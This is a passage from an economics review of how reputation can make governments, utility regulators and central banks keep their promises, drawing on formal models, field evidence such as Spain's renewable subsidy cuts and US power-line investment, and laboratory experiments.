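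Frequent small crises are especially damaging to trust. In the example, if a crisis did the government almost no harm, trust would become impossible once crises struck more than about 12% of the time, however patient the government was. Severe crises don't have this effect, because a government that badly needs its citizens' help in a crisis has more to lose from their distrust.

Acharya and colleagues also find that the government and society can both do better if citizens think the government might be a benevolent type that raises taxes only in a crisis, though some of the loss remains. A regulator might therefore let outsiders check its reasons for a revision, or state in advance when one is allowed.

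### Firms that leave and firms that stay

A government can build a reputation only if firms stay long enough to see how it behaves. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo 2025) studies a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones, in a relationship that their actions can end permanently. Luo shows that the risk of exit can make reputation worthless even to an extremely patient player whose actions are all visible. In standard theory, by contrast, a sufficiently patient player can profit from a reputation because the early years of building it hardly matter.

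In the example of recovery after a betrayal, full trust returned after four kept promises. If firms had a 30% chance each year of giving up for good while they were still suspicious, the relationship would survive those four years only 24% of the time. Exit also matters once trust is complete. If the relationship has a chance x of ending each year even though the government behaves well, the government's effective discount factor is 0.95 × (1 − x), which falls below the required 0.88 once x exceeds about 7%.

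Luo identifies two conditions that restore the value of a reputation. The relationship must be likely enough to continue to make good behavior worthwhile, and the short-lived players must act the same way whenever they hold the same belief about the long-lived one. The second condition rules out cases in which they abandon a government for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness. Under both conditions, even an opportunistic government keeps its word in every period.

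In Luo's model, exit ends the whole relationship, but in practice a government that loses one firm may still have others to deal with. The threat of permanent departure does have one advantage over the threat to stop investing, because a firm that has moved its business elsewhere is harder to win back. The government therefore has less hope of negotiating its way out of the consequences.

Firms that stay for decades create a different problem, which *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation* (Özdoğan and Barlo, 2021) shows for a regulator with a reputation for diligent auditing. The firm is tempted to cheat, and the regulator is tempted to skip costly audits. The firm thinks the regulator may be a tough type who always audits.

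If the regulator faces a new firm each period, its reputation can last forever. Once firms fear the regulator enough, they behave honestly, and an audit of an honest firm would find nothing. Firms then have no evidence about whether the regulator is still auditing, and no single firm wants to risk finding out. The regulator can stop auditing, and firms will still behave honestly. This is an exception to Cripps and colleagues' result, because outsiders learn about the regulator only when a firm misbehaves.

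A patient firm that faces the same regulator every year has more reason to find out what kind of regulator it is, since it can use that knowledge in later years. Özdoğan and Barlo assume that such a firm cheats with a small probability each time and gradually discovers that nobody is checking. They prove that if both sides are patient, this experimentation rules out permanent good behavior. The same small probability of cheating makes little difference when firms are short-lived.

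### Reputations for toughness and leniency

A regulator that wants firms to fear its audits is building a different reputation from one for keeping promises. Bank *stress tests*, in which a regulator examines whether a bank could survive a severe shock, show how the two can differ. *Stress Testing and Bank Lending* (Shapiro and Zeng, 2020) models a bank that must raise more capital if it fails the test. The bank doesn't know whether its regulator is lenient and passes everyone, strict and fails everyone, or strategic and concerned with the overall benefit to society.

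A strategic regulator may deliberately give a bank the wrong result in the first test to influence what the bank does before the second. It may pass a weak bank to appear lenient and encourage lending, or fail a sound bank to appear strict and discourage risk-taking. Either policy can be self-fulfilling. For example, if banks expect a strategic regulator to be strict, they interpret a pass as a sign that their regulator is lenient and take more risk, which gives a strategic regulator even more reason to be strict. Shapiro and Zeng show that when an equilibrium with honest grading also exists, society is better off in that one.

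They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of regulators behaving this way. Their indirect evidence includes a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that American state regulators rated banks more highly than federal regulators did, and that more banks failed as a result. But the state regulators may have given those ratings out of concern for the local economy, not to build a reputation.

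Regulators may also want to look competent. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) studies depositors who rely on a regulator to keep unsound banks out of the market. If the regulator closes a bank it once approved, depositors may doubt its judgement and withdraw money from other banks it approved, even if those banks have nothing else in common. Secretly letting the weak bank stay open may therefore be better for society.

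In the model, this is worthwhile only for a regulator with a middling reputation. Depositors trust a very good regulator even after a failure, and banks approved by a very bad one aren't worth saving. Morrison and White point to the 2007–08 financial crisis, when the British bank Northern Rock suffered a run after the Bank of England announced emergency support, while HBOS and RBS received secret loans and had no run. Three banks are too few to show that secrecy made the difference.

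Each of these reputations can conflict with a reputation for keeping promises. A regulator that has promised to judge banks on their merits breaks that promise if it fails a sound bank just to look strict. Secret forbearance makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the regulator applies its rules as promised. And a price cut that pushes wasteful firms to control their costs may also discourage careful firms from investing.

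In the running example, the government gains 15 now by breaking its promise and loses 38 in future cooperation. Suppose the breach also makes it look tough to other firms, and they behave better as a result. If their better behavior is worth more than about 1.2 a year to the government from the next year on, it gains overall by breaking its promise, even though it is patient and every firm saw the breach.

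## Why is the problem harder for a regulator than for a central bank?

Economists worked out much of this theory for inflation before they applied it to utilities. A central bank that promises stable prices can gain by breaking its promise, as a regulator can, but in the usual models it needs only a little patience to keep its word. Levine, Stern and Trillas (2005) found in *Utility price regulation and time inconsistency* that reputation can solve either problem if the policymaker looks far enough ahead, but that the regulator's problem is more serious.

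### The inflation game

The best-known model of a central bank's reputation comes from Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. Unions and employers agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms sell, and firms hire more people. A central bank that wants more employment is therefore tempted to create a surprise. In the notation that Levine and colleagues used in their 2003 paper, and leaving out random shocks, the bank's loss each year is

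π² + b(ξ(π − πᵉ) − u)²

- π is actual inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they set wages.
- ξ is the amount by which employment rises for each point of surprise inflation.
- u is the unemployment that remains when there is no surprise. The bank would like less of it, because taxes and unemployment benefits discourage some work that would be worth doing.
- b is the weight that the bank puts on employment relative to inflation.

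The bank wants to minimize this loss. Both terms are squared, so a large miss is much worse than a small one. The table sets b and ξ to 1 and u to 5 percentage points, the values Levine and colleagues chose for a numerical illustration.

| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank keeps a promise of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
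| The bank breaks it and surprises people | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| People foresee the breach | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

With these values, the bank does best by choosing inflation halfway between what people expect and 5%. If they expect zero, it chooses 2.5%, and if they expect 2.5%, it chooses 3.75%. People who understand this will expect 5%, the only rate at which the bank gains nothing by surprising them. The country then has 5% inflation and the same unemployment as before. As in the utility example, the policymaker is worse off because it is free to do what looks best each year.

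### How much patience does a central bank need?

The temptation G is the 12.5 that the bank saves by surprising people once. If people never trust it again, it loses L = 25 in each later year, the difference between 50 and 25. The patience condition δ ≥ G/(G + L) then gives a threshold of 12.5/37.5, or one third. For other values,

G = b²ξ²u²/(1 + bξ²) and L = b²ξ²u²

Dividing G by G + L cancels most of the symbols, including u, and leaves

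δ ≥ 1/(2 + bξ²)

Since b and ξ² are positive, this threshold is always below one half. A threshold of one third is very easy to meet. If a round lasts a year, the bank would break its promise only if it discounted the future at more than 200% a year. Even a governor who cared about nothing after leaving office, and had only a 36% chance of staying in office each year, would keep the promise at the usual δ of 0.95.

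A central bank gains little from a surprise because it works only until people next set wages. The bank loses more from a single year of lost trust than it gained from the surprise. In the running example of the regulated firm, though, G is 15 and L is 2, so the government gains as much at once as it would from seven and a half years of cooperation.

Barro and Gordon reached a less optimistic result. In their model, each extra point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit, and people distrust the bank for only one year after it breaks a promise. G and L are then equal, but the loss comes a year later and counts for less, so it can't outweigh the temptation. A promise of zero inflation therefore fails for any δ below 1. The table compares the patience required in each game.

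| Game | Trust returns after one year | Trust never returns |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, loss as in Levine and colleagues, b = ξ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Inflation, loss as in Barro and Gordon | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Regulated firm, running example | No δ is high enough | 0.88 |

The failure in Barro and Gordon's version is also mild, because a bank that can't credibly promise zero inflation can credibly promise something close to it. Allowing a little inflation does almost no harm but makes a surprise noticeably less attractive. The lowest rate the bank can credibly promise is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) times the rate people would expect if they didn't trust it. When δ is 0.95, that fraction is about 2.6%, so if people would expect 5% inflation without trust, the bank can credibly promise 0.13%.

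Barro and Gordon's model also allows the temptation to vary. Surprise inflation is worth more in a war or a recession, and the best rule permits it then. To stop people from expecting inflation all the time, the bank has to accept unexpectedly low inflation in quiet years, even though this raises unemployment. They describe this as investing in credibility when surprise inflation would bring little benefit, and using that credibility when the benefit is large. The ideal version of this rule isn't credible in their model either, but a weaker version is.

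The gap between 0.33 and 0.88 does not measure how much harder a regulator's problem is, because the values of G and L in the running example are invented and a threshold also depends on how long a round lasts. Suppose each round of the running example took ten years. The temptation would still be 15, but the loss from a round without trust would be about 16, and the threshold would drop to 0.48. The government's discount factor would also drop, from 0.95 to about 0.60, so it would still keep its promise. The difference in structure holds beyond this example. In these inflation games G is never larger than L, whereas nothing in the regulator's game limits how much larger G can be.

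### Old plant keeps working after a breach

If a regulator cuts the price below what it promised, a utility's owner may never build another power station, but the existing ones continue to supply electricity. The running example makes the regulator's promise too credible because it implausibly assumes that the government starts to lose the full 2 a year as soon as firms stop investing. Levine and colleagues concluded in 2005 that even a far-sighted regulator may be unable to sustain efficient investment through reputation if capital wears out slowly and demand grows slowly. Salant and Woroch's condition that capital should wear out fast enough is consistent with that conclusion.

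A simple extension of the running example illustrates the effect (it is an invented illustration, not the model of Levine and colleagues). Let d be the share of the plant that wears out each year, and g the yearly growth in demand. If nobody invests after a breach, the share of demand that the old plant can still serve after t years is xᵗ, where

x = (1 − d)/(1 + g)

Suppose that the government loses cooperation only on the part of demand that the old plant can't serve. Its loss in year t is then L(1 − xᵗ), which starts small and approaches L. Adding up all the years, discounted to today, gives

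[Lδ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − x)/(1 − δx)

The first factor is the familiar 38. The second is a fraction that gets smaller as the plant lasts longer.

| Depreciation (d) | Demand growth (g) | Loss in year 10 | Today's value of the whole loss | Does it cover the temptation of 15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant replaced every year | 0 | 2.00 | 38 | Yes |
| 5% | 0 | 0.80 | 19.5 | Yes |
| 2% | 0 | 0.37 | 11.0 | No |
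| 2% | 3% | 0.78 | 19.2 | Yes |

The regulator's promise fails only when long-lived plant is combined with flat demand. If demand doesn't grow, the promise holds only if plant depreciates by at least about 3.2% a year. If depreciation is 2%, demand has to grow by at least about 1.2% a year. If demand shrinks as fast as the plant wears out, the regulator loses nothing by breaking the promise, because it never needs the firm to invest again.

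The example probably understates how much growth helps, because it holds L at 2 a year even as the market expands. If the benefit of cooperation grew with demand, the loss in the last row would be about 64. The example may also understate the damage from long-lived plant, because it keeps the temptation at 15 in every row. A regulator may have more to take from a utility that has built up decades' worth of plant than from one that replaces its equipment every few years.

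In the third row, cooperation fails only narrowly for a patient government, and a δ of 0.96 would sustain it. Impatient officials fall much further short. The officials in the earlier example, who have a 0.9 chance of staying each year and care about nothing after they leave, faced a loss of 11.8 when cooperation ended at once. Their loss is only about 3.1 with depreciation of 5%, and about 1.5 with 2%, because durable plant postpones most of the harm until after they have left. *The Economic and Political Realities of Regulation* describes the same mismatch in utility regulation, where firms plan investments over several decades and politicians plan only as far as the next election.

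Wage agreements don't last that long. If they run for a year or two, people's distrust affects nearly all of them soon after the central bank breaks a promise, so the bank can't keep benefiting from the trust it earned before.

The contrast between the two problems is weaker when a central bank is under pressure to reduce the government's debts than when it is thinking only about jobs. Surprise inflation lets a government repay its bonds in money that buys less, which Barro and Gordon compare to an unexpected tax on existing capital. In 1981, when American public debt was about $1 trillion, one extra percentage point of surprise inflation cut the debt's real value by roughly $10 billion, about as much as the government received from a whole year of money creation. Lenders who have bought a thirty-year bond are in much the same position as the owners of a power station. They can refuse to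 lend again, but a government with long-dated debt and little new borrowing won't feel the effect for years. If most of the debt falls due soon, lenders can demand higher interest almost at once, just as a regulator needs investors again sooner when assets depreciate quickly.

### Many wage-setters and a few firms

In the inflation game, the central bank faces millions of people who each take the overall outcome as given, while a regulator may face a single firm. This might make the regulator's promises seem less credible, since one firm can privately agree to overlook a broken promise, which millions of wage-setters could hardly do. A large firm may also hold back investment to influence the regulator, whereas no single wage-setter can influence a central bank this way. Bouvard and Jullien's network operator does this to leave the regulator less to gain from a price cut.

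But dealing with only a few firms also has advantages. A single firm knows precisely what the regulator promised it and has a strong incentive to check whether the promise was kept. It can also decide by itself how to respond to a breach. Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to determine how long distrust will last in their model. They partly avoid this problem by having the policymaker announce a rule at the start, which everyone then uses to judge its conduct. One firm and its regulator seem more likely to share such an understanding than a whole population.

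A regulated firm may also have many investors. The small shareholders Blackmon and Zeckhauser describe behave much like wage-setters, each protecting itself by expecting the worst. The number of players therefore doesn't clearly make the problem easier for either a regulator or a central bank. It matters most where a firm finances its own investments and can't easily sell to anyone else, because the firm and the regulator are then most likely to bargain directly, which takes the place of distrust among many investors.

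### Who can see a breach?

Statistical offices usually publish inflation every month, and anyone can compare it with a target. But regulators make decisions about particular companies, often in technical documents hundreds of pages long. One such decision may concern *depreciation*, the schedule on which customers repay the cost of a firm's equipment. A regulator that delays repayment can later decide that the old equipment is worth less.

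*Time Consistency in Regulatory Price Setting* tested for such a reversal in Australia. It compared the schedule that the telecommunications regulator set at the start of a regulatory period with the amounts the regulator later allowed the firm to recover, and concluded that the regulator had been time-inconsistent. Ordinary customers and investors in other industries would be unlikely to attempt this comparison. One case can't show how common such reversals are, but it shows that outsiders can sometimes detect them if a regulator puts its original plan in writing.

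A regulator's results are no easier to judge than its decisions. Levine and colleagues point out that good regulation may make equipment last longer and so reduce the need for investment, which makes investment a less reliable test of a regulator than it looks. Prices are also ambiguous. Falling prices may be a sign of success in an American state, but in India or Russia, where prices may be too low to cover the cost of the service, rising prices may be a better sign.

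Central banks have a version of this problem. When a shock such as an oil-price rise threatens jobs, the best policy in the inflation game is to let inflation rise somewhat. With b and ξ equal to 1, an honest bank responds to a shock of 5 points with inflation of 2.5%, the same rate that a cheating bank produces in a year without a shock. People see the inflation rate but may not be able to tell which happened. Barro and Gordon suggest that people would then withdraw their trust whenever inflation passed some critical level, and would sometimes punish a bank that had done nothing wrong.

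People get more chances to learn whether a central bank keeps its promises than whether a regulator does. Suppose inflation shocks average zero and are typically about 5 points. An honest bank's average inflation over five years will usually be within about one point of zero, while a bank that nobody trusts will average close to 5%, so five annual figures are usually enough to tell them apart. A regulator that reviews prices every five years gives firms only one decision to judge it by in that time.

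A hidden breach does more harm when plant is long-lived. In the original example, firms needed to notice 39% of breaches for the government to keep its promises. With depreciation of 5% and no growth, the total loss is smaller and firms would need to notice 77%.

A regulator would be easier to judge if it committed to a fixed formula, but a formula can't allow for everything that might happen to an industry. Levine and colleagues find that rules that adapt to changing circumstances are hard for outsiders to monitor and hard to sustain through reputation, because an honest revision can look like a broken promise.

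*The Economic and Political Realities of Regulation* offers a more practical remedy, which is to base prices on detailed company accounts. It argues that this approach was meant to constrain the regulator more than the utility, because published accounts stopped regulators and politicians from setting prices unrelated to actual costs. It adds that the British regulator lacked good data of this kind at its first price review. A regulator that wants to be trusted can therefore give up some of its secrecy.

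### What markets can reveal

Investors continually reveal what they think of a central bank through bond prices. Many governments sell both ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and the gap between the two yields is a rough measure of the inflation investors expect. The measure is rough because investors also want compensation for uncertainty and may prefer whichever bond is easier to sell. Still, a central bank can check the gap the day after an announcement.

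Credibility is harder to measure precisely for a regulator than for a central bank. Levine and colleagues expect investors who fear that a regulator will break its promises to demand a higher return, which raises a utility's cost of capital. A sudden increase after a ruling would be evidence of lost trust. But the cost of capital also depends on demand, fuel prices, new technology and the quality of the company's managers. Researchers would have to compare similar firms under different regulators to separate these influences, and not every utility has publicly traded shares from which to estimate its cost of capital.

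Even if breaches could be measured reliably, a regulator might still break its promises. When investors lose trust in a government's promise of low inflation, the government pays more on everything it borrows from then on. When they lose trust in a regulator, the higher return they demand applies mainly to new investment, and a utility with plenty of durable plant needs little of that. Existing debt deters a breach somewhat, because if the utility has to refinance its loans often and the regulator has to let it recover the interest, customers will start paying for the breach long before the plant wears out. This deterrent disappears if the regulator can refuse to pass the extra interest on to customers.

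### Does the central bank deserve to be the model?

Central banks do lose credibility. British governments tried targets for the money supply from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s and later a fixed exchange rate, which they abandoned under pressure in 1992. Inflation was controlled far better under the inflation targets that followed, so trust can evidently return after a public failure. But because the system also changed, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the government's own good conduct. Levine and colleagues observe that central bank governors in developing countries who are independent on paper often leave after a change of government, and they include Argentina as an example.

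A more recent test came when consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the United States in the year to June 2022 and by 11.1% in Britain in the year to October 2022, against targets of 2%. American measures of long-term expected inflation moved much less, so people seem to have expected inflation to come back down. This could be because the Federal Reserve had a strong reputation, or because people blamed the energy and supply shocks of the time and did not think it had broken a promise. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how people would react if they knew a central bank had deliberately broken its word.

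There is also a dispute about whether the temptation exists. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, argued that a central bank without a binding rule will produce excessive inflation on average. In their 1983 paper, they used the same reasoning to explain why money grew rapidly in wartime and why American inflation and the underlying rate of unemployment had risen together over the previous ten to fifteen years. These patterns fit the model but have other possible explanations. Governments at war need money whether or not the public is fooled, and policymakers in the 1970s might have misjudged the economy.

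Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, objected that central bankers know that pushing unemployment too low causes inflation, so they don't try. In the model, this amounts to setting u to zero. The bank then has no reason to surprise anyone, and it would deliver zero inflation even if it didn't care about its reputation.

Levine and colleagues report general agreement that countries with independent central banks have lower and steadier inflation, but they doubt that independence is necessarily the cause. Germany created a strongly independent central bank after the war because its history had made people fear inflation. Britain gave its central bank control of interest rates in 1997, when inflation had been fairly low for years and all the main parties wanted to keep it low. Public opinion might have produced low inflation in both countries even without independent central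 banks.

A regulator usually lacks this support. Levine and colleagues note that people in many countries still remember very high inflation and the damage it did, while utility regulators outside the United States have a short history. Voters also pay higher prices when a central bank breaks its promise and lets inflation rise, but when a regulator breaks its promise by underpaying a utility, their bills are lower for as long as the old plant keeps running.

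If Blinder is right, regulators are at an even greater disadvantage. A central bank can remove its temptation by no longer trying to push unemployment below its underlying rate, whereas a regulator would have to stop wanting lower bills for customers, and seeking them is usually part of its job. But the low inflation of recent decades would then be poor evidence that reputation can make a tempted government keep its promises, because the central banks that achieved it may not have been tempted.

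## What do investment data and laboratory experiments show?

A government may keep a promise because it fears losing firms' trust, but also because a court might have stopped a breach or because it had nothing to gain from one, so a kept promise alone does not show that reputation works. Guthrie describes a case from the 1990s, when the US federal energy regulator made the owners of transmission lines carry electricity for rival generators. Competition could have pushed prices below what utilities needed to recover the cost of their older plants, with an estimated shortfall of $100 billion to $200 billion. The regulator nonetheless reaffirmed that utilities could recover legitimate and prudent costs of this kind from customers who left them.

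The regulator resisted a strong temptation to break its promise. It may have wanted to keep the trust of investors it would need later. But the utilities would surely have sued if it had broken the promise, and they had influence in Congress. Those pressures could also explain its restraint, so the case is consistent with the reputation explanation but isn't good evidence for it.

Broken promises can be more informative. If firms treat a breach as evidence about the government, firms that lost nothing should also become more cautious. If only the injured firm cuts investment, the reason may be that it has less money to spend. Laboratory experiments provide a more direct test, because the experimenter can remove the courts, set the gain from breaking a promise, and observe what people do.

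### Underinvestment in American power lines

*Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation* (Lim and Yurukoglu, 2018) studies the companies that deliver electricity over local lines to American homes and businesses. These companies can reduce power cuts by spending more, such as by burying lines in stormy areas. But once a line is underground, the state commission that sets prices can lower the company's return, and the company can't dig the line up and sell it.

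American customers lost power for around 145 minutes a year on average, and customers in most European countries for much less. Terrain and weather differ too much between the continents for this to prove underinvestment. Lim and Yurukoglu instead used past data to work out how much investment it takes to prevent a given amount of lost power, and compared this cost with businesses' own survey answers about what outages cost them. They concluded that companies were investing too little. An earlier version of *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation* called the problem severe. (Businesses may exaggerate their losses in surveys, which would make the shortfall look larger than it is.)

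Too little investment could have causes other than distrust, so the economists built a model of how companies and commissions respond to each other:

1. The company looks ahead to the returns that it expects future commissions to allow, and chooses how much to invest.
2. The commission, which wants low prices for consumers and cannot bind itself, sets the return.
3. The researchers search for the values of the model's unknown quantities, such as how much commissioners care about low prices, that best reproduce the data for 1990 to 2011.
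4. They then run the model again with a commission that can fix future returns in advance for each level of capital.

*Infrastructure investment and regulation*, the economists' own summary of the research in Microeconomic Insights, reports that with full commitment, the value of the companies' capital would be about 60% higher and outages would fall by 18%. From the average of 145 minutes, that is a reduction of about 26 minutes a year.

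The 60% measures the value of commitment in the model, not how often commissions broke their word. Nobody in the model keeps a promise to protect a reputation, because both sides respond only to present conditions, such as the size of the network and the politics of the commission, and ignore whether the commission kept earlier promises. If fear of losing trust does restrain actual commissions, that restraint would appear in the estimates as something else, probably a greater concern for the companies' profits. The study is therefore good evidence that the lack of commitment causes large losses, but it can't show how much loss reputation has already prevented.

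A typical commission has five members who serve about four years, and its party balance often shifts with elections for governor. In Michigan, the share of Republican commissioners fell steeply after voters elected a Democratic governor in 2002 and began to rise again after a Republican regained the office. Lim and Yurukoglu found that commissions with more Republicans allowed higher returns, and that companies expecting high returns invested more and had fewer outages. In their model, the most conservative regulators achieve roughly half of the improvement that full commitment would bring.

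These regulators seem easier to trust because they gain less from cutting the price, not because they fear the consequences more. In the running example, officials who cared only about their own years in office broke their promise because the gain of 15 exceeded the future loss of 11.8. If sympathy for shareholders reduced the gain to 11, the same officials would keep their promise.

Sympathetic regulators also seem to tolerate more waste. About 7% of the electricity that distributors buy is lost on the way to customers. A well-run company can reduce these losses by hiring good engineers or buying power from closer by, but it has little reason to, because regulators let it charge customers for nearly all the electricity it buys, including what it loses. Companies under more Republican commissions lost significantly more, which Lim and Yurukoglu attribute to less close monitoring. In another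 simulation, they had regulators set charges to eliminate avoidable losses, and the gain to consumers outweighed the burden of the extra effort on companies. The best regulator would be generous about returns and strict about waste, but regulators seldom seem to be both.

Elections don't assign commissioners at random, and states that elect Republicans may differ in other ways that affect investment. The changes within a state over time are therefore more convincing than comparisons between states, but a change of governor can coincide with a change in the economy.

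In 2011 Illinois tried a legal remedy, a law that bypassed the usual price-setting process and authorized $2.6 billion of investment by ComEd, the distributor for the Chicago area. One aim was to cut outages by 20%. According to Microeconomic Insights, investment by Illinois utilities then rose relative to that of surrounding utilities. This suggests that firms respond to a firmer promise, although some of the increase was simply the investment the law had authorized. The comparison does not show whether a promise without the law would have had the same effect.

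### Did the nuclear write-offs frighten other utilities?

In the 1980s, American regulators refused to let utilities recover some $19 billion of nuclear construction costs, a decision that looks more like an actual breach. To test whether it was one, Lyon and Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, examined investment by all the electric utilities under each state's regulator, including those that had recovered their costs in full.

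The comparison works because the two explanations predict different behavior from utilities that had no costs disallowed. If a regulator disallows costs because the money is already spent and voters want lower bills, every utility in the state has reason to expect the same treatment and should invest less. But if the regulator is penalizing one company for managing a project badly, well-run utilities in the state have little reason to cut investment. Lyon and Mayo found little evidence of opportunism, which suggests that the disallowances were closer to penalties for bad management than to broken promises.

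That is reassuring about the regulators, but not necessarily about whether reputation keeps governments to their promises. If the regulators were honestly judging waste, they broke no promise, so the episode doesn't show what happens to a government that does. If some of the rulings were breaches, the other firms' lack of reaction would be worrying, because losing the trust of a single firm may not be enough to deter a government.

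The bystanders might also have stayed calm for reasons unrelated to honesty. Many utilities had more generating capacity than they needed in the 1980s, so they may have had no construction plans to cancel. Others may have seen nuclear power as a special case. Guthrie interprets the drop in investment after the disallowances as a response to risk, since regulators had moved the risk of cost overruns from customers back to shareholders. Investors can react strongly to such a change even if they don't believe regulators broke a promise.

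An increase in investment can also be misread. In 2003 the US federal regulator announced that telephone companies would not have to share new fiber-optic networks with competitors, and an appeals court upheld the exemption the following March. The companies soon announced more investment, and Verizon announced a new fiber network that July. Because they had obtained better terms and a favorable court ruling, their spending is not evidence that they trusted the regulator more than before.

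### Spain's payments for renewable energy

In 2007 Spain made an unusually specific promise. Royal Decree 661/2007 offered most solar plants between €0.42 and €0.44 per kilowatt-hour for 25 years, about ten times the wholesale price of electricity, and 80% of that rate afterwards. Under the decree, future rate revisions would not apply to plants already in operation. The government had planned for about 400 megawatts of solar panels on these terms, but investors had built more than 3,000 megawatts by the end of 2008.

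Over the next few years, it cut the payments to existing plants several times.

| Year | Change for plants already operating |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Solar plants get the promised rate only up to a yearly cap on hours, and not at all after year 25 (soon moved to year 30) |
| 2012 | A law imposes a 7% tax on all generators' electricity revenue, starting in 2013 |
| 2013 | The promised rates end, and owners get what the government calculates a standard plant needs for a "reasonable" return |
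| 2014 | The government sets that return at about 7.4% a year before tax over a plant's whole life, counting what it has already earned |

The government had a serious fiscal case. For years Spain had kept regulated charges below the recognized costs of the electricity system. By 2013 the resulting debt, which customers would eventually have to repay, was approaching €30 billion, and about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. The government argued that solar owners were making excessive profits and that the electricity law had promised them only a reasonable return. Spain's highest courts upheld the changes.

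This is a better test than the nuclear write-offs, because the rates were written down and the plants were not unusually wasteful. The government also had a clear temptation to pay less than it had promised, since a solar panel costs almost nothing to run and its owner will keep it running at nearly any price. Wren-Lewis's model, in which governments share returns in good times and seize them in bad ones, fits the sequence of events quite well. What the government promised is still debatable, because a company that read the decree would have expected a fixed price, while a lawyer who read the older law might have expected only a reasonable return.

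Wind power investment in Spain collapsed, with new capacity falling from more than 1,000 megawatts in 2012 to 27 in 2014 and none in 2015. Distrust of the government can't be the whole explanation, and may not be the main one. Even investors who trusted the government would have had little reason to build, because it had stopped offering support to new plants in January 2012, electricity demand was falling, and the country already had more power stations than it needed.

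Financing costs are equally hard to interpret. Investors who expect further cuts should demand a higher return, but the euro crisis was also affecting borrowing costs at the time. The Spanish government's ten-year borrowing rate was above 7% in July 2012 and below 2% by the end of 2014. Changes that large would hide the effect of the renewable cuts in any simple before-and-after comparison.

Investors came back, and in 2019 they added more than 4,000 megawatts of solar power. By then, solar panels had become so cheap that many plants could make money by selling electricity at market prices, so their owners needed a government promise much less than the investors of 2007 had. The new investment therefore does not show that trust had recovered in five years.

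Foreign investors could also take Spain to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, an international agreement from the 1990s, and they brought about fifty claims. A tribunal rejected one of the earliest, which the investor Charanne had brought over the 2010 cuts. Tribunals were much more critical of the overhaul of 2013 and 2014. In 2017 one awarded €128 million to Eiser, an investor in solar thermal plants, though a review committee annulled that award in 2020 because an arbitrator had not disclosed his ties to an expert in the case. Spain lost most of the other decided cases, and the awards against it came to well over €1 billion.

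At the start of 2026, most of this money was still unpaid. Spain maintained that European Union law barred it from paying investors from other member states, and the European Commission had ruled in March 2025 that paying one of the awards would be illegal state aid. Creditors were pursuing Spanish assets through courts in the United States, Britain, Australia and elsewhere. Investors in Spain therefore had more than the government's reputation to rely on, but the treaty did not prevent the cuts.

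Spain also tried to settle through a 2019 decree, which let owners of older plants keep the return of about 7.4% until 2031 if they gave up their arbitration claims or awards. Other plants received about 7.1%, which the government could revise after six years. The offer resembles the compensation that injured firms might demand before they cooperate again, except that the return was no higher than the one the government had already imposed on them.

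### Peasants and dictators

Outside the laboratory, the law, the economy and firms' expectations all change at once. Economists at Texas A&M University avoided these simultaneous changes by using a laboratory game. *Commitment, Discretion and Reputation in Noncooperative Games* (Walters, 1991), an undergraduate thesis, presented the game as a simple version of the problem of a *capital levy*, a tax on wealth that people have already accumulated.

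One player, the peasant, has some beans and decides how many to eat and how many to plant. Planted beans yield a larger harvest, which the other player, the dictator, can tax. In the commitment version, the dictator fixes the tax rate before the peasant plants. Under discretion, the dictator chooses the rate after the harvest, when the peasant, like a utility that has finished building a power station, can no longer undo the investment. A dictator who cares only about revenue then taxes away the whole harvest.

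Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters (1995) found in *Commitment versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game* that commitment significantly increased efficiency. This confirms that people in the peasant's position respond to protection, but it doesn't show whether a lasting relationship could provide that protection.

The same three economists tested that in a 2001 paper, using an experiment in which a peasant and a dictator met repeatedly with no known last round. They varied the peasant's endowment and the return on planted beans. According to the summary in Duffy and Heinemann's *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment* (2021), reputation was an imperfect substitute for commitment, but a closer one when planting was more profitable.

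The patience condition predicts the second result. Suppose the peasant has 100 beans, planting yields 25% more, and the dictator promises a tax that leaves the peasant with 100 of the 125. By taking the whole harvest, the dictator gains 100 at once and loses 25 in every later round. The required δ is 100/125, or 0.8. If planting doubles the beans, the harvest is 200, the temptation is still 100, and the loss rises to 100 a round. A δ of 0.5 is then enough. In general, with a return of r on planted beans, the threshold is

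δ ≥ 1/(1 + r)

and the size of the endowment cancels out. A government should therefore find it easier to keep faith with very productive investments than with marginal ones. In this game, neither a court nor a lack of temptation can explain a low tax after the harvest, which makes it cleaner evidence for reputation than any of the field studies. Some dictators may still have held back out of fairness, though fairness alone would not obviously make them more restrained when the return was higher.

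### Central bankers with containers of water

Duffy and Heinemann ran a much larger experiment on the inflation game. They put students into groups of five, with one as the central banker and four as the public. The banker moved water between two containers, where water in the first stood for unemployment and water in the second for inflation. Duffy and Heinemann never mentioned inflation or unemployment to the students, in case the words influenced them.

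In the basic version, the four members of the public forecast how much water would end up in the second container, and earned more the closer they came. The banker saw the average forecast and a random shock, then decided how much water to move. The banker earned less the further the first container was from 120 units and the second from 40. Moving more water than people expected brought the first container closer to its target, so the banker was tempted to surprise them. After each round, the game continued with probability 5/6, which makes δ about 0.83.

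Six versions of the experiment involved 80 students each, half of them in Berlin and half in Pittsburgh. A seventh, in California, had 56 students and gave the decision to committees of three. Inflation would average 40 if people trusted the banker and the banker deserved it, and 80 without any trust.

| Version | Average inflation | Banker's payoff in early rounds | Banker's payoff in late rounds |
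|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment: the banker's choice comes first and binds | 45 | 87% | 92% |
| Discretion: the banker chooses after seeing forecasts | 75 | 65% | 64% |
| Discretion, with a non-binding announcement | 69 | 91% | 73% |
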